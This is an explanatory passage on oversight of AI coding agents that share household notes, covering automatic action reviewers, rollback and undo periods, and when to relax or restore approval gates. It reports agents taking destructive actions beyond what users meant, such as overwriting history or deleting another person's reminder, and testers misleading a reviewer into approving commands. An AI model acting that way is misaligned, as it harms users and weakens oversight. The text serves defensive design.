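| What runs without review | Reading files and editing inside the project folder | Anything the sandbox allows |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and relevant results |
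| Overreach missed in the maker's test | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| When it stops trying | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The two miss rates aren't comparable, because one test used real incidents and the other used invented ones. Neither company claims its reviewer is infallible. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled their reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped, and Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

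According to Anthropic, when the classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for consent. In one example, a user told the agent to "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. It could likewise treat Ana's request to tidy the reminders as consent to delete Tom's.

By default, neither Claude Code nor Codex reviews a line that the agent adds to notes in a folder it is allowed to edit. In Claude Code, Ana can change this by adding an explicit ask rule for the insurance folder. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, such rules still prompt in auto mode. In Codex, she could put the shared notes outside the sandbox, so that every merge into them needs a review.

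Even then, the reviewer would mostly judge whether the change was dangerous or unauthorised. Claude Code's classifier couldn't compare the line with the insurer's letter because it doesn't see the contents of files the agent has read. Anthropic leaves them out so that instructions hidden in a file can't sway the decision. The Codex reviewer can see such material and occasionally looks things up, but its standard policy covers leaks, stolen passwords, weakened security and destructive actions, not false statements about renewal. To catch those, a household would need a reviewer instructed mainly to compare each claim with its source.

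### Rollback and undo periods

Append-only storage keeps every old version of an entry, so Tom's reminder would still exist after Ana's agent deleted it. It also preserves raw records, which helped agents more than rewritten lessons did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But someone has to notice that the reminder is missing before they look for it.

Zhong and colleagues built and tested a recovery system called YoloFS, which sits between an agent and the computer's files. The agent's changes go to a staging area, and only the user can apply them to the real files. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. If the agent sees damage, it can return to an earlier snapshot, and a log keeps the steps it abandoned.

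With YoloFS, Claude Code undid the damage by itself in eight of the 11 hidden-damage tests mentioned earlier, without being told to look for any. In one, it ran a program meant to tidy code formatting, saw that two documents had disappeared, and undid the change. Without YoloFS, it failed ten of the tests and asked the user before going ahead in the other.

The projects in these tests had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted document was easy to notice. In one of the three cases that the agent missed, a setup script replaced the user's settings with defaults, and the agent considered this normal. Ana's agent would have the same trouble with the reminder, because it deleted the reminder on purpose and a list of changes would only confirm that the deletion had worked.

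YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine tasks, it needed 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and its success rate was almost the same. This count excludes the user's final review, so the design moves much of the checking to the end instead of removing it.

Recovery often fails in practice. Among the public reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the harm was repairable, 40% of it could not be fully repaired. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but in 10% of cases they noticed only later, and in 8% the affected user never did. False notes are probably more likely than deleted files to be noticed late or never. Rollback also can't undo some harm, such as an agent reading a password, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files. Git stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete, so a household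 also needs a backup that its agents can't change.

An *undo period* gives people a fixed time to cancel a change. For reversible actions, Yan suggests either a short countdown in which the user can stop the action before it runs, or a chance to undo it afterwards. For edits to notes, an undo period of a day might work better, with a message showing the old and new text next to an undo button.

Silence then counts as consent, whereas an approval step blocks the change until someone agrees. If nobody reads the messages, the change is automatic. An undo period works for the bin day because Ana will recognise a wrong one at a glance. It helps much less with the insurance line, which would look as harmless in a message as it did in a proposal. Other agents also need to be told that an entry is provisional, or Tom's agent may act on it before the undo period ends.

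### Splitting the record by kind of content

Some people decide what to automate by the type of content instead of by risk. *Syncing my AI coding assistant across machines* (Popov, 2026) describes sharing Claude Code's files between an office desktop and a laptop. Popov writes the settings, custom commands and similar files himself and commits changes to them deliberately in git, so he can compare versions and undo a bad edit. A program called Syncthing copies the transcripts, histories, caches and agent memories, which change constantly, in the background and keeps the most recent version.

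This split makes sense for a single user with two computers. Nobody wants to approve a transcript every few seconds, and a separate commit for each would bury the changes that matter. But agent memories are among the files that sync silently. If Ana and Tom copied the arrangement, their household rules would be handled carefully, while the false insurance line would spread between their agents without anyone seeing it. If both agents edited the same memory, one version could also replace the other without anyone being asked.

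Ana and Tom would need to divide the memories further. Transcripts and caches can sync silently, since they record what happened and agents shouldn't treat them as instructions. Any statement that another agent will act on should become a proposal and follow the routes in the table.

Popov tells git to ignore the whole folder except for the items he names, so a new kind of file stays out until he decides to include it. A household's approval gate is worth setting up the same way, with a list of the kinds of change that may merge automatically and approval required for everything else. If an agent later creates a new folder, changes to it would need approval until the household adds them to the list.

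He also limits alerts to machines that haven't synced for more than a day or two. The laptop disconnects whenever he closes it, so he would soon learn to ignore alerts if he got one for every disconnection.

### Relaxing a gate

Ana and Tom can start with more approvals than they need and remove some as they gather evidence that the agent is reliable. They should do this separately for each kind of change, because an agent that has repaired a hundred links correctly may still misread insurance letters.

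The evidence for which steps can safely be automated starts with a log of corrections. For each proposal, the software records the kind of change, the agent's text, its source, Ana's decision and any edits she made.

Next, the household runs the automatic route alongside the manual one. The software records what it would have merged, but Ana still decides. After a few months, she can see how many wrong entries it would have let in and how many good ones it would have held back. OpenAI made a similar comparison before relying on Auto-review, whose reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that employees had approved. The comparison showed that the reviewer would rarely block requests that employees would approve, but it didn't measure how many of the employees' approvals were mistakes. Ana therefore needs to check her own decisions against the sources during the trial.

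An agent that makes no errors in a trial may still make them later. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent merges is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly 3/n. After 100 merges without an error, the error rate could therefore still be as high as 3%. At three merges a day, that rate would put a wrong entry in the notes about every 11 days.

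To bring the bound down to 1%, Ana needs 300 proposals without an error, which would take 100 days if she counts all the household's updates. Insurance letters might produce only four proposals a year, so reaching 300 from those alone would take 75 years. A track record therefore can't justify removing the gate for rare changes with serious consequences.

The formula also assumes that Ana would have found any error. If she catches only 60%, the bound after 100 apparently clean merges rises to 3/(0.6 × 100), or 5%. The formula also requires the proposals to be independent. Fifty entries from one scanned folder may all be right because the scans were unusually clear, so they are much weaker evidence than fifty letters from different senders.

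Once a kind of change merges automatically, Ana should keep checking a random sample against the sources. If she checks one in ten of 90 monthly updates, she looks at nine. If the error rate jumped to 10%, she would have a 61% chance of finding at least one error that month, but at 2% the chance would be only 17%. She can therefore catch a sudden failure this way, but would be slow to notice a gradual one.

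### Restoring a gate

Since sampling is slow, some events should bring the gate back before anyone finds an error:

- A new model or a new version of the agent may make different mistakes, even if it makes fewer.
- A new data source, such as another insurer or a different scanning app, can produce documents unlike those in the trial.
- Changed instructions or permissions can alter what the agent proposes.
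- A new use of the notes, such as an agent that starts paying bills from them, makes old kinds of error more expensive.
- A request to reorganise many notes at once is riskier than the small edits that earned the agent its freedom.

Agents often get a new model through an automatic update, which Ana may not notice. If each entry's provenance includes the model version, the software can restore the approval step when the version changes.

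Ana can give the new model the letters from her log and compare its answers with the corrected entries, which might take an afternoon instead of 100 days. A clean result would justify a shorter trial, but she would still need one because the log contains only the kinds of letter that the household has already received.

One serious error in the sample should also bring back approval for that kind of change until Ana knows the cause. Claude Code and Codex both stop after three refusals in a row, on the assumption that a cluster of refusals means something has gone wrong, but a household gets far fewer chances to notice a problem. After an error, Ana also has to check the entries from the same period that weren't sampled, because the sample contains only a tenth of the total.
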